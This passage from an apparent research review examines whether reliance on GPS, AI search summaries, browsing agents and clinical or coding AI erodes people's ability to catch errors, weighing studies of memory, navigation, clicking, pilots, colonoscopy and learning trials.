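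The researchers also tested whether a warning helps. In one experiment, 94 percent of 32 students accepted an added word in the first round. The researchers then told them what had happened, and 72 percent accepted another added word in the next round. A second experiment, with 160 people, used free recall, so participants typed only the words they believed they had seen. The share who included the added word fell from 78 to 41 percent among those told about the first change, and went from 65 to 58 percent among those who were not told.

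The warning helped people tell false words from genuine ones rather than just making them more cautious, since they still included nearly all of the genuine words. The d′ measure that Gan and Gan recommend gives a rough comparison if leaving out a word counts as rejecting it. The warned group's score rose from about 0.7 to 1.5, while the unwarned group's fell from about 1.2 to 1.0. The groups' scores differed even before the warning, which shows how noisy these figures are when each person sees one altered word per round. Four in ten people still included a false word minutes after learning that someone had tampered with their list. If warnings work no better with agents, a notice that "the agent can make mistakes" will leave many errors uncaught.

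None of this shows that people lost an ability, since a few rounds of typing can't weaken anyone's memory. People who use browsing agents might do worse than the students, who had typed every real word themselves less than a minute earlier. An agent's user may never have seen the page an answer came from. Risko and colleagues also expect people to do worse after days or months. But agent users might do better in another respect, because the lists consisted of unrelated words and the students couldn't reason that one looked wrong. A traveller who remembers nothing about a hotel's page can still find its price suspicious. Skill can therefore help more in catching errors on the web, so perhaps more would be lost if it faded.

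### Following a route and choosing one

Research on satellite navigation, unlike the list experiments, includes people who have used a tool for years. In *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory during Self-guided Navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments where they had to find their way without directions. Those who had used GPS more over their lives tended to have worse spatial memory. Three years after the first tests, they retested 13 of the drivers and found that spatial memory had declined more steeply in the heavier GPS users.

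The first result is a correlation, and causation could run the other way, because people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation by noting that heavy users had not rated their sense of direction as poor. This is some evidence, but people can misjudge their sense of direction, and heavy users may differ in other ways, such as how often they drive to new places. The correlation may also be weak. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission that reviews research of this kind, puts it between −0.20 and −0.22. At that strength, GPS use would account for 4 or 5 percent of the variation in people's scores, and a sample of 50 would be too small to distinguish the correlation reliably from chance.

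Of these results, only the retest could show a lost ability, because it measured change in the same people. *Cognitive Debt* goes too far in saying it confirms that GPS use caused the decline. Nobody assigned the drivers to use GPS more or less, and something else could have affected both their driving and their memory. With 13 people, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 would pass the usual test of significance, so a group this small either misses a modest effect or tends to exaggerate it. A meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, also links heavier use to poorer knowledge of the surroundings and a weaker sense of direction. Pooling studies makes the link more credible but cannot show whether GPS use weakens navigation or weaker navigators use GPS more.

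Experiments can establish the direction of cause, though so far only for a single outing. Ishikawa, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008), in *Wayfinding with a GPS-based Mobile Navigation System*, had people walk unfamiliar routes in a Japanese city with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after first walking the route with a guide. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than both other groups. They were also slower than the guided group, pointed less accurately towards their starting point and drew poorer sketch maps. They had only just picked up the device, so they had failed to store the layout rather than lost an ability. The small screens of the time may have caused part of their trouble, and the guided group had already seen the streets.

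People who follow directions store less partly because they make no choices. *Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation* (Chrastil and Warren, 2015) tested the effects of choosing a path and physically walking it separately. People learned where eight objects stood in a virtual hedge maze. Some walked through it and others watched a video, and within each group some chose their own path while others followed a set one. Afterwards, everyone had to walk from one object to another, often with the usual way blocked. Among the walkers, those who had chosen their path found better routes. Walking by itself did not have that effect. Making decisions therefore seems to help people learn how places connect. Chrastil and Warren had found in earlier work that it did little for knowledge of distances and directions, which depended on bodily movement.

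Watching a browsing agent resembles following the set path by video. The user sees the search results, the hotel page and the checkout, but does not decide which result to open or what to do when a filter hides the cancellation terms. If the comparison holds, they would learn less about how the site is organized and be less able to find a fact another way when the agent misses it. A user who never opens the trace doesn't even see the pages. The comparison is loose, since a website has no distances and a search box lets people jump to a page without knowing what lies between. Many people will also never need that hotel's site again, in which case it won't matter that they didn't learn it.

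### Drivers who followed wrong directions

The laboratory studies measured what people learned when the directions were right. For *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues instead collected 158 news reports of serious incidents involving navigation devices, including fatal crashes and drivers stranded in remote places. Some of the problems began with map data that lacked something a driver needed to know, such as the surface of a road.

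Most of these cases can't show that drivers have forgotten how to navigate, because seeing that a road has turned into a track or leads into water takes no sense of direction. A driver who sees this and carries on shows automation bias, while one who isn't looking may be complacent or distracted. Lost ability is a better explanation when the driver couldn't have seen the error from the car, for example when a device directs someone to a distant town of the same name and they don't notice that they are heading the wrong way. Even then, the driver may never have known the region.

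News reports also cover the dramatic cases and leave out the wrong turns that drivers corrected. The collection has no comparison group of drivers with paper maps, who also crash and get lost. For both reasons, it cannot show that navigation devices made driving more dangerous overall. It does show that people sometimes follow a trusted tool past clear physical warnings, even when their own safety is at stake. The hotel customer whose "refund" turns out to be credit gets no such warning and has less reason to look for one.

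### Directions that mention landmarks

If people fail to learn a route because the device gives them nothing to attend to, better directions might help. *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems Lead to Incidental Spatial Learning* (Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss, 2017) tested this with people driving through a simulated city. Some heard ordinary spoken instructions to turn at the next junction, while others heard instructions that named a landmark at the junction and added a detail about it. Nobody had told them to learn the route, but those who heard about the landmarks later remembered more about the places where they had turned. *Landmark-based Navigation Instructions Improve Incidental Spatial Knowledge Acquisition in Real-world Environments* (Wunderlich and Gramann, 2021) found a similar benefit for people walking through a real city.

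These experiments support the view that much of the harm from navigation devices comes from people never storing information about the route, because changing a few words in the directions was enough to help them remember some of it. They also show that people can learn something while a tool does the work. For a browsing agent, the equivalent of a landmark might be the detail that decided a choice, such as "this rate is cheaper because cancelling earns credit, not money". But neither experiment gave people bad directions, so neither tested whether remembering landmarks helps people notice a wrong turn and object to it.

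## What happens to searching and source-checking when AI reads the web?

An ordinary search engine finds pages and leaves people to read and judge them. AI tools now do much of the reading too. Some put a summary above the search results, while browsing agents open the pages and report back. In experiments, people who relied on AI answers learned less about a topic and often repeated the AI's mistakes. Browsing records also show that people rarely open the pages a summary cites. These findings are good evidence that people check less, but they do not show that people have become worse at checking.

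### The steps of a search

To find out how far a hotel is from the congress centre without AI, the Lisbon traveller writes a query, chooses which results to open, reads those pages, compares the answers, and revises the query if they conflict. An AI summary takes over the choosing, reading and comparing, while an agent can take over every step.

| Step | With an AI summary | With a browsing agent |
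|---|---|---|
| Forming a query | The user types it | The user describes the task and the agent writes the queries |
| Choosing results | The software picks pages to cite, but the user can open others | The agent picks them |
| Reading | The user reads the summary | The agent reads the pages and the user reads its answer |
| Comparing sources | The software merges them into one text | The agent compares them, or stops at the first |
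| Revising the query | The user decides whether to search again | The agent decides |

People who read AI summaries still decide whether to search again, but with less information. Someone who opens two pages and sees the same walk listed as five minutes on one and 35 on the other has a reason to keep looking. A summary that gives only the five-minute figure removes that reason. Users of an agent may not know what it searched for unless they open the record of its steps.

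### Learning from a summary

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, on how the missing steps affect learning. In most experiments, people learned about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot or ordinary Google links, then wrote advice for a friend.

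*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, which had 1,104 participants. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things than those who used Google. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote, which was shorter and more like everyone else's. *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (Price, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 1,501 people judged such advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. These readers found the advice based on AI less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

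One possible explanation is that Google showed people more varied information. To test this, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. They also compared Google's ordinary results with its AI summaries, called AI Overviews. People who read summaries still gained shallower knowledge, so the format seems to matter as well as the content.

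In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), Melumad describes a further experiment with a chatbot that showed live web links beside its answers. Once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to explore the original sources, and they still learned less than people who used standard Google. The links in an agent's trace may have just as little effect if its answer already looks complete.

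These experiments are limited evidence about oversight. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that the researchers judged depth of knowledge from participants' own reports, human evaluations and analysis of the text. None of these shows whether a person can spot a false claim. The participants' pay also did not depend on the quality of their advice, although the pattern held for topics that mattered to them personally. People who read summaries reported learning less, so they did not show the inflated sense of knowledge that Fisher and colleagues found after ordinary searches.

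Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, tested knowledge more directly. They randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google, with AI Overviews switched off. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day on the topic for eight days and kept a diary. In the final test, they answered factual questions, evaluated two meal plans and wrote a plan of their own.

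The ChatGPT group scored lower on average, especially on questions that required them to apply or evaluate what they had learned. Their diaries suggest this was because they let ChatGPT select much of the information, and it tended to give ready-made solutions more than the principles behind them.

Judging a meal plan, like judging a hotel that an agent has picked, requires some knowledge of what a good answer looks like, so people who let AI do their reading may be less able to recognise a bad one. But that would be because they had learned less about the subject. Mittal and colleagues did not test whether the ChatGPT users had become worse at searching, and eight days would be a short time to lose a skill built up over years.

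### When the AI is wrong

Shallow knowledge matters most when the AI makes a mistake. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and choose between pairs of cars. The better car had more cargo space for its length with the back seats folded down. Some participants used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the others used a conventional search engine.

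Overall, the AI users took about 1.6 minutes per comparison and the search engine users took 3.4. The groups were about equally accurate on the first four comparisons, at 95 and 92 percent. The fifth involved a car for which the AI tool often gave the cargo space with the seats up. On that comparison, accuracy fell to 47 percent among the AI users but was 93 percent among the search engine users.

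Even the 47 percent figure overstates how careful the AI users were. Of the 51 people in that group, 24 chose correctly because the tool had given them correct information. The tool tended to do this when people reworded the question or split it into smaller ones. The other 27 received the wrong answer and accepted it. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was abnormally small for a large car.

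Lost skill can't explain this result. The researchers assigned people to the tools at random, so both groups should have been about equally good at searching. Complacency may have played a part, since the tool had usually been right four times in a row. The search-engine users also opened product pages, which may have listed both measurements and made the difference obvious. The AI users accepted a measurement without checking what it meant, much as a traveller might accept "refundable" without checking the hotel's terms.

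In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether colours could make people more careful. All 120 participants used AI search. For some, the tool marked a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. Others saw both these red marks and green marks on more probable numbers. On a comparison designed to produce an error, 26 percent of people chose correctly without colours, 53 percent with red alone and 58 percent with both.

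The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw none. This suggests that many of them could respond sensibly to a doubtful number once something drew their attention to it.

Even with the colours, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car, and the benefit would probably be smaller on the real web. The researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult comparison, so asking again usually produced the right answer, but a real system might repeat its mistake. The researchers also chose an error that the model was uncertain about. An agent that confidently interprets "refundable" as hotel credit would not trigger a red mark.

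### How often people open the sources

Outside experiments, people seldom open the pages that an AI summary cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
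| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Summaries appeared more often for long searches and questions, which might lead to fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the differences remained after they allowed for the type of query and each person's habits, though they make no causal claim. They repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some of the pages may have differed from those people saw in March.

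A randomised field experiment provides firmer evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicking. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites the experiment, in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and raised the number of searches without a click by 33 percent. Users did not report being any more satisfied. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a newer finding by the research firm SparkToro that as many as 68 percent of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website. That figure covers searches with and without summaries, so it is not comparable with Pew's.

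Readers usually have to open a source to find out whether a summary misstates it, so fewer clicks mean less checking. This reduces one part of the catch rate, the chance that people look in the right place. The click data don't show whether people would recognise an error if they did look.

People also have good reasons not to click. The answer may match what they already know, or it may not matter much, as with the year a film came out. Some may check later or on another site, which Pew's count of the next action would miss. People also click for reasons other than checking, such as to shop or watch a video. Even without a summary, people clicked on a result in only 15 percent of visits. Showing that people had lost skill would require testing how well they search without the summaries.

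People who click less could still lose skill over time because they get less practice. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* followed people's browsing in 2022 and 2023. From about 20 weeks after they started using a language model, people searched substantially less and visited fewer small websites, though they kept going to their usual ones.

By contrast, *Beyond Search* (2026) associates using language models with exploring more of the web. In its regression results, people visited about two more sites when they used a chatbot and a search engine together. They may have used both because their questions were harder, so this doesn't show that chatbots made them explore. Still, chatbot users are not necessarily giving up practice at searching. People who use an agent, however, have less reason to visit any site themselves.

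### Leaving a page to check it

When people do open a source, they still have to decide whether to trust it. Professional fact-checkers use a method called lateral reading, in which they open new tabs to find out who is behind an unfamiliar page and what other sources say, rather than studying the page itself closely. A traveller who did this with the list of "best hotels near the congress centre" might discover that its publisher earns a commission on bookings.

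*When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) cites research by Pimentel in which students became better at telling high-quality science websites from poor ones. The students combined lateral reading with three other techniques, including checking for conflicts of interest and making informed use of Wikipedia, so the result doesn't show how much lateral reading contributed by itself. It also doesn't show whether the students kept using it.

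Dabran-Zivan and colleagues also watched 30 adults research everyday science questions in 2023, such as whether a friend should buy an expensive detox kit. Each person used both Google and Bing-Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot that cited its sources. On Google, everyone consulted at least three sources, and 23 people visited official ones, such as health ministry or academic pages. Only one person looked up an author, so full lateral reading was rare even without AI.

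Half of the participants opened pages that Bing-Chat cited, to check whether it had summarised them accurately rather than to investigate the pages themselves. This kind of check can catch a claim that goes beyond its source, which Huang and colleagues found to be a common fault in agents' work. It would not help with the hotel list, because the list does describe the hotel as five minutes away. The Bing-Chat study was small, and its participants probably clicked more than usual because researchers were watching.

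A newer experiment suggests that people can still check sources when they use AI. In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) gave 96 students a problem about an online shop's after-sales rules. The students had ChatGPT, a search engine or both, and the researchers told all of them to verify their information.

| | ChatGPT only | Search engine only | Both |
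|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to cross-check a claim | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Copied AI output directly | 44% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Trust in the task's tools and results, out of 5 | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Time for two tasks, in minutes | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Score on the second task | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

The ChatGPT group's low rate of cross-checking is partly due to the study's design. Those students could not open outside websites, so the researchers counted asking ChatGPT for a second source as an attempt to cross-check. A more informative comparison is between students with both tools and those with only a search engine. Students with both tools checked about as often, finished sooner and did better on the second task. People using Melumad and Yun's linked chatbot also had access to sources, but their task was to write advice rather than verify claims. Access to sources may help only if people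 also have a reason to use them.

Users of a browsing agent can still do some lateral reading without seeing its sources. The traveller can measure the walk on a map without knowing where the agent got its figure. But to find out who is behind a source, they need its name, which they would have to look for in the trace. They also lose cues that might have made them suspicious. A results page shows the list's title, its web address and perhaps a label marking it as an advertisement, while the agent's answer may contain only "five minutes from the congress centre". Someone good at lateral reading might therefore not use it because nothing prompts them to.

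Wharton Human-AI Research's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* describes Melumad's concern that students and people early in their careers may come to rely on AI before they have learned to research a topic in depth. They might then never develop that skill, but her experiments did not follow anyone long enough to test this.

### Surveys of critical thinking

Two widely cited surveys seem to offer more direct evidence that AI weakens people's judgement. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the UK and found that heavier users of AI tools tended to score lower on critical thinking. They also reported more cognitive offloading, which Gerlich proposed as the link between AI use and lower scores. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the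 AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

Gerlich's correlation could arise without AI having any effect on thinking. People who dislike demanding mental work may use AI more, and age or education could influence both AI use and test scores. Offloading may statistically link AI use to test scores, but a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. Questionnaires can also create or exaggerate a correlation, for example if people who like to see themselves as independent thinkers understate their AI use and overstate how carefully they evaluate what they read.

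Lee and colleagues measured what workers remembered about their own effort, and workers may not notice a check they failed to make, just as the 27 people who accepted the wrong cargo space did not notice their mistake. Less effort may also be sensible when the task is easy and the tool is reliable. The workers said they spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it, which might give them practice at oversight. The link with confidence is plausible, since students in Ma and colleagues' experiment who trusted their tools more also cross-checked less. But the tools they were given affected both their trust and their opportunities to check.

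These surveys can show where people believe they have stopped thinking carefully. They cannot support the stronger claim in *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) that relying too much on AI makes critical thinking waste away. *Brainrot* also reports a search of the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, which found none on deskilling. This count understates the work on the subject, because researchers in psychology and education publish elsewhere. Stronger evidence would come from randomised trials that take the AI away and test what people can still do.

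## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when a machine does the work?

Researchers can test whether a tool has weakened people's abilities by taking it away and seeing what they can still do. They have done this with pilots, doctors, programmers and students, and one accounting firm did it unintentionally with its own staff. Experienced people usually keep well-practised movements better than the thinking that goes with them, though few studies measured the same people before and after. The evidence that AI stops beginners from learning is stronger because it comes from randomised trials. Most of these studies tested whether people could do a task themselves, but overseeing a browsing agent means checking the agent's work.

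### How fast unused skills fade

The best-known review of skill loss is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which drew on 53 articles. In those studies, people trained on a task, went some time without practice, and were tested again. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the results by length of the gap, with losses measured in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation would take an average trainee down to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group.

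| Time without practice | Average loss | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | None | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 |

Tatel's text gives a higher figure, 1.40, for gaps of more than a year. Longer gaps went with larger losses overall, but the figures don't rise steadily, probably because each row combines different tasks. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year, so the review provides little evidence about someone who hands their bookings to an agent for two years.

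Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost more on cognitive tasks, which involve solving problems and making decisions (an average loss of 1.15), than on physical tasks, which involve strength and coordination (0.75). Checking an agent's work is almost entirely cognitive, so the larger figure seems more relevant to its users. It may overstate their losses, though, because the cognitive tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which people probably forget faster than the fact that hotels add cleaning charges at checkout. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis limited to training relevant to workplaces, found a much smaller average loss of 0.38. It found almost no loss within a day and larger losses after that, but no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

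Tatel's own meta-analysis covers far more research, with 457 sources, but only skills that involve movement, such as surgical procedures. In the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months without using a skill, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months. These rates don't apply directly to web browsing, where the movements are trivial and the hard part is knowing what to look for.

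Users of browsing agents would probably lose skill more slowly than any of these figures suggest. Many of them have booked rooms by hand for years, while the people in the studies had often just finished training. The browsing they still do may also help, since Tatel found signs that even occasional practice slows the loss. Relearning is also usually quicker than learning. Tatel describes a psychologist, Swift, who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Swift and other early researchers who experimented on themselves could not match their old performance at first, but regained it faster than they had first acquired it.

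### Pilots who stopped navigating

Airline pilots are more like agent users than people who stop practising altogether are, because automation does much of the pilots' work while they watch it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it.

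The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, switched off. When they flew an arrival without either, they strayed significantly from 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with 4 speeds and 1 altitude with everything switched on. Their control was worse in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they strayed significantly from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

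The pilots had more trouble navigating without the computer. None of them practised this, and only one got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four didn't set the final course printed on their charts, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all of them still remembered how to operate the older radio equipment. They went wrong because they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

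Casner and colleagues also tested something close to oversight. They secretly disabled the automatic warnings and created three instrument faults. In each case, at least 15 of the 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong. Yet when the altimeter failed, only 11 compared it with another altimeter, and 12 followed the faulty reading until they had left their assigned altitude. In terms of the catch rate, the pilots looked and partly recognised the error, but often failed to diagnose it or act in time. Similarly, a traveller might remark that €142 is cheap for that weekend but book the room anyway.

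Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so these results don't prove that automation caused a decline. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. Casner and colleagues also describe an older study that gives better evidence of loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

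Watching the automation closely may preserve some thinking skills. Casner and colleagues asked pilots in the simulator about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the flight lose the skill of navigating it. The correlation would also appear if inattentive pilots navigated badly that day without having lost any skill, and the estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 16 pilots. If habitual inattention does erode skill, a user who follows each step in an agent's trace would keep more skill than one who reads only the final answer.

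### Doctors working without their AI

The most widely reported evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in the 648 examinations they did without the software.

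The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But every centre introduced the software, so there was no comparison group, and anything else that changed that winter could have contributed.

One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall, because the largest drop was at the centre with the highest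 initial rate, where a return towards the average was most likely. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the average number found hardly changed.

The examinations done with AI also give a reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, compared with 28.4 percent of examinations before they had the software. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but such software usually raises detection in trials, so a lower rate suggests that the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit because exposure to AI had made doctors worse at the examinations they did without it.

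Even if the software did cause the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The centres switched the software on and off by date, so the doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be more like complacency than a lost ability, and doctors might reverse it by paying closer attention.

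A newer study found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
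|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate was significantly different after AI than before. The less experienced group's apparent gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. They suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

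The Norwegian study could still have missed a loss. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study also counted only larger polyps, so it would have missed any decline in spotting small ones. Still, Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI also did not decline. An editorial about that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The contested drop in that study, over three months, is weak evidence that experienced people lose a skill they still practise.

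### Accountants who lost their software

The colonoscopy software only assisted doctors, while a browsing agent can take over a whole task. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that had automated more of its work. For years, its staff had relied on software to do the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, the staff struggled to do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had realised how much knowledge had been lost.

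Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Because the software worked well, staff paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its output less carefully. As their knowledge faded, they had to rely on the software even more. The case suggests how complacency could turn into deskilling, and why people might not notice until the tool fails or disappears. Someone whose agent has always dealt with the cancellation terms would likewise have no chance to notice that they can no longer interpret them.

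The evidence is a reconstruction from one firm and includes no test of what staff could do before the software arrived. Staff who joined later may never have learned the work, which would be a failure to gain skills rather than a loss of them. Fixed-asset accounting also depends on specialised rules that few people use outside work, so the staff may have lost more skill than someone who delegates hotel bookings would.

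### Programmers and students who were still learning

Researchers can test for missed learning in a single session by randomly giving some beginners AI and then testing everyone without it. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, asked 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers, to write short programs with a Python library they had not used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

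The engineers who had used AI averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those who had not. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference in time was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code. The trial is unusually relevant to oversight because the quiz tested whether people could understand and check code rather than write it. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them what the faults looked like.

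Some ways of using AI seemed to preserve learning:

- Some engineers had the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it.
- Others asked for an explanation together with the code.
- A third group asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves.

People who worked in these ways averaged 65 percent or more on the quiz. Those who handed the coding to the AI, or relied on it to fix their errors, averaged less than 40 percent. However, between two and seven people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves. More curious or capable engineers may have asked more questions, and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

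*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger trial, in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, a tutoring chatbot or no AI. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The plain one would give answers, while the tutor was instructed to give hints that teachers had helped to prepare. Because the trial varied the AI itself, the students' own choices can't explain the difference in results between the two chatbots.

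The plain chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48 percent, and the tutor chatbot raised them by 127 percent. In an exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor avoided most of this harm, but they did only about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

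A teenager whose first bookings all go through an agent would be in a similar position to the students with the plain chatbot, since the agent delivers a result without teaching them how to get it. The teenager might learn even less, because the students at least had to read the problem and enter an answer. But the teenager would also have less to learn, since a few visits to a checkout page may be enough to teach someone about late fees, while school mathematics takes years of practice.

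### What happened after 15 minutes of help

The students and engineers were learning something new. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that a few minutes of AI help could also affect how adults did on tasks most of them already knew how to do. Their three online experiments had 1,222 participants in total, all in the US.

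In the first, people worked on 15 fraction problems for about 13 minutes. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and already had the solution to each problem, so people could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

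People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of the last three problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent. The assistant users also skipped more of these problems, 20 percent compared with 11 percent.

To remove people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded from that comparison anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant. More weak solvers therefore probably remained in the AI group, which would have widened the gap.

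The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluding people based on their results. This time, the exclusions removed about 12 percent of one group and 13 percent of the other. The researchers also gave the people working alone a panel of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the assistant, so that both groups were interrupted. The gap shrank to 6 points.

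The third experiment used reading comprehension. Participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
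| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in solving were statistically significant in all three experiments. The difference in skipping was not significant in the second, which had the best design for fractions, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it makes them do worse.

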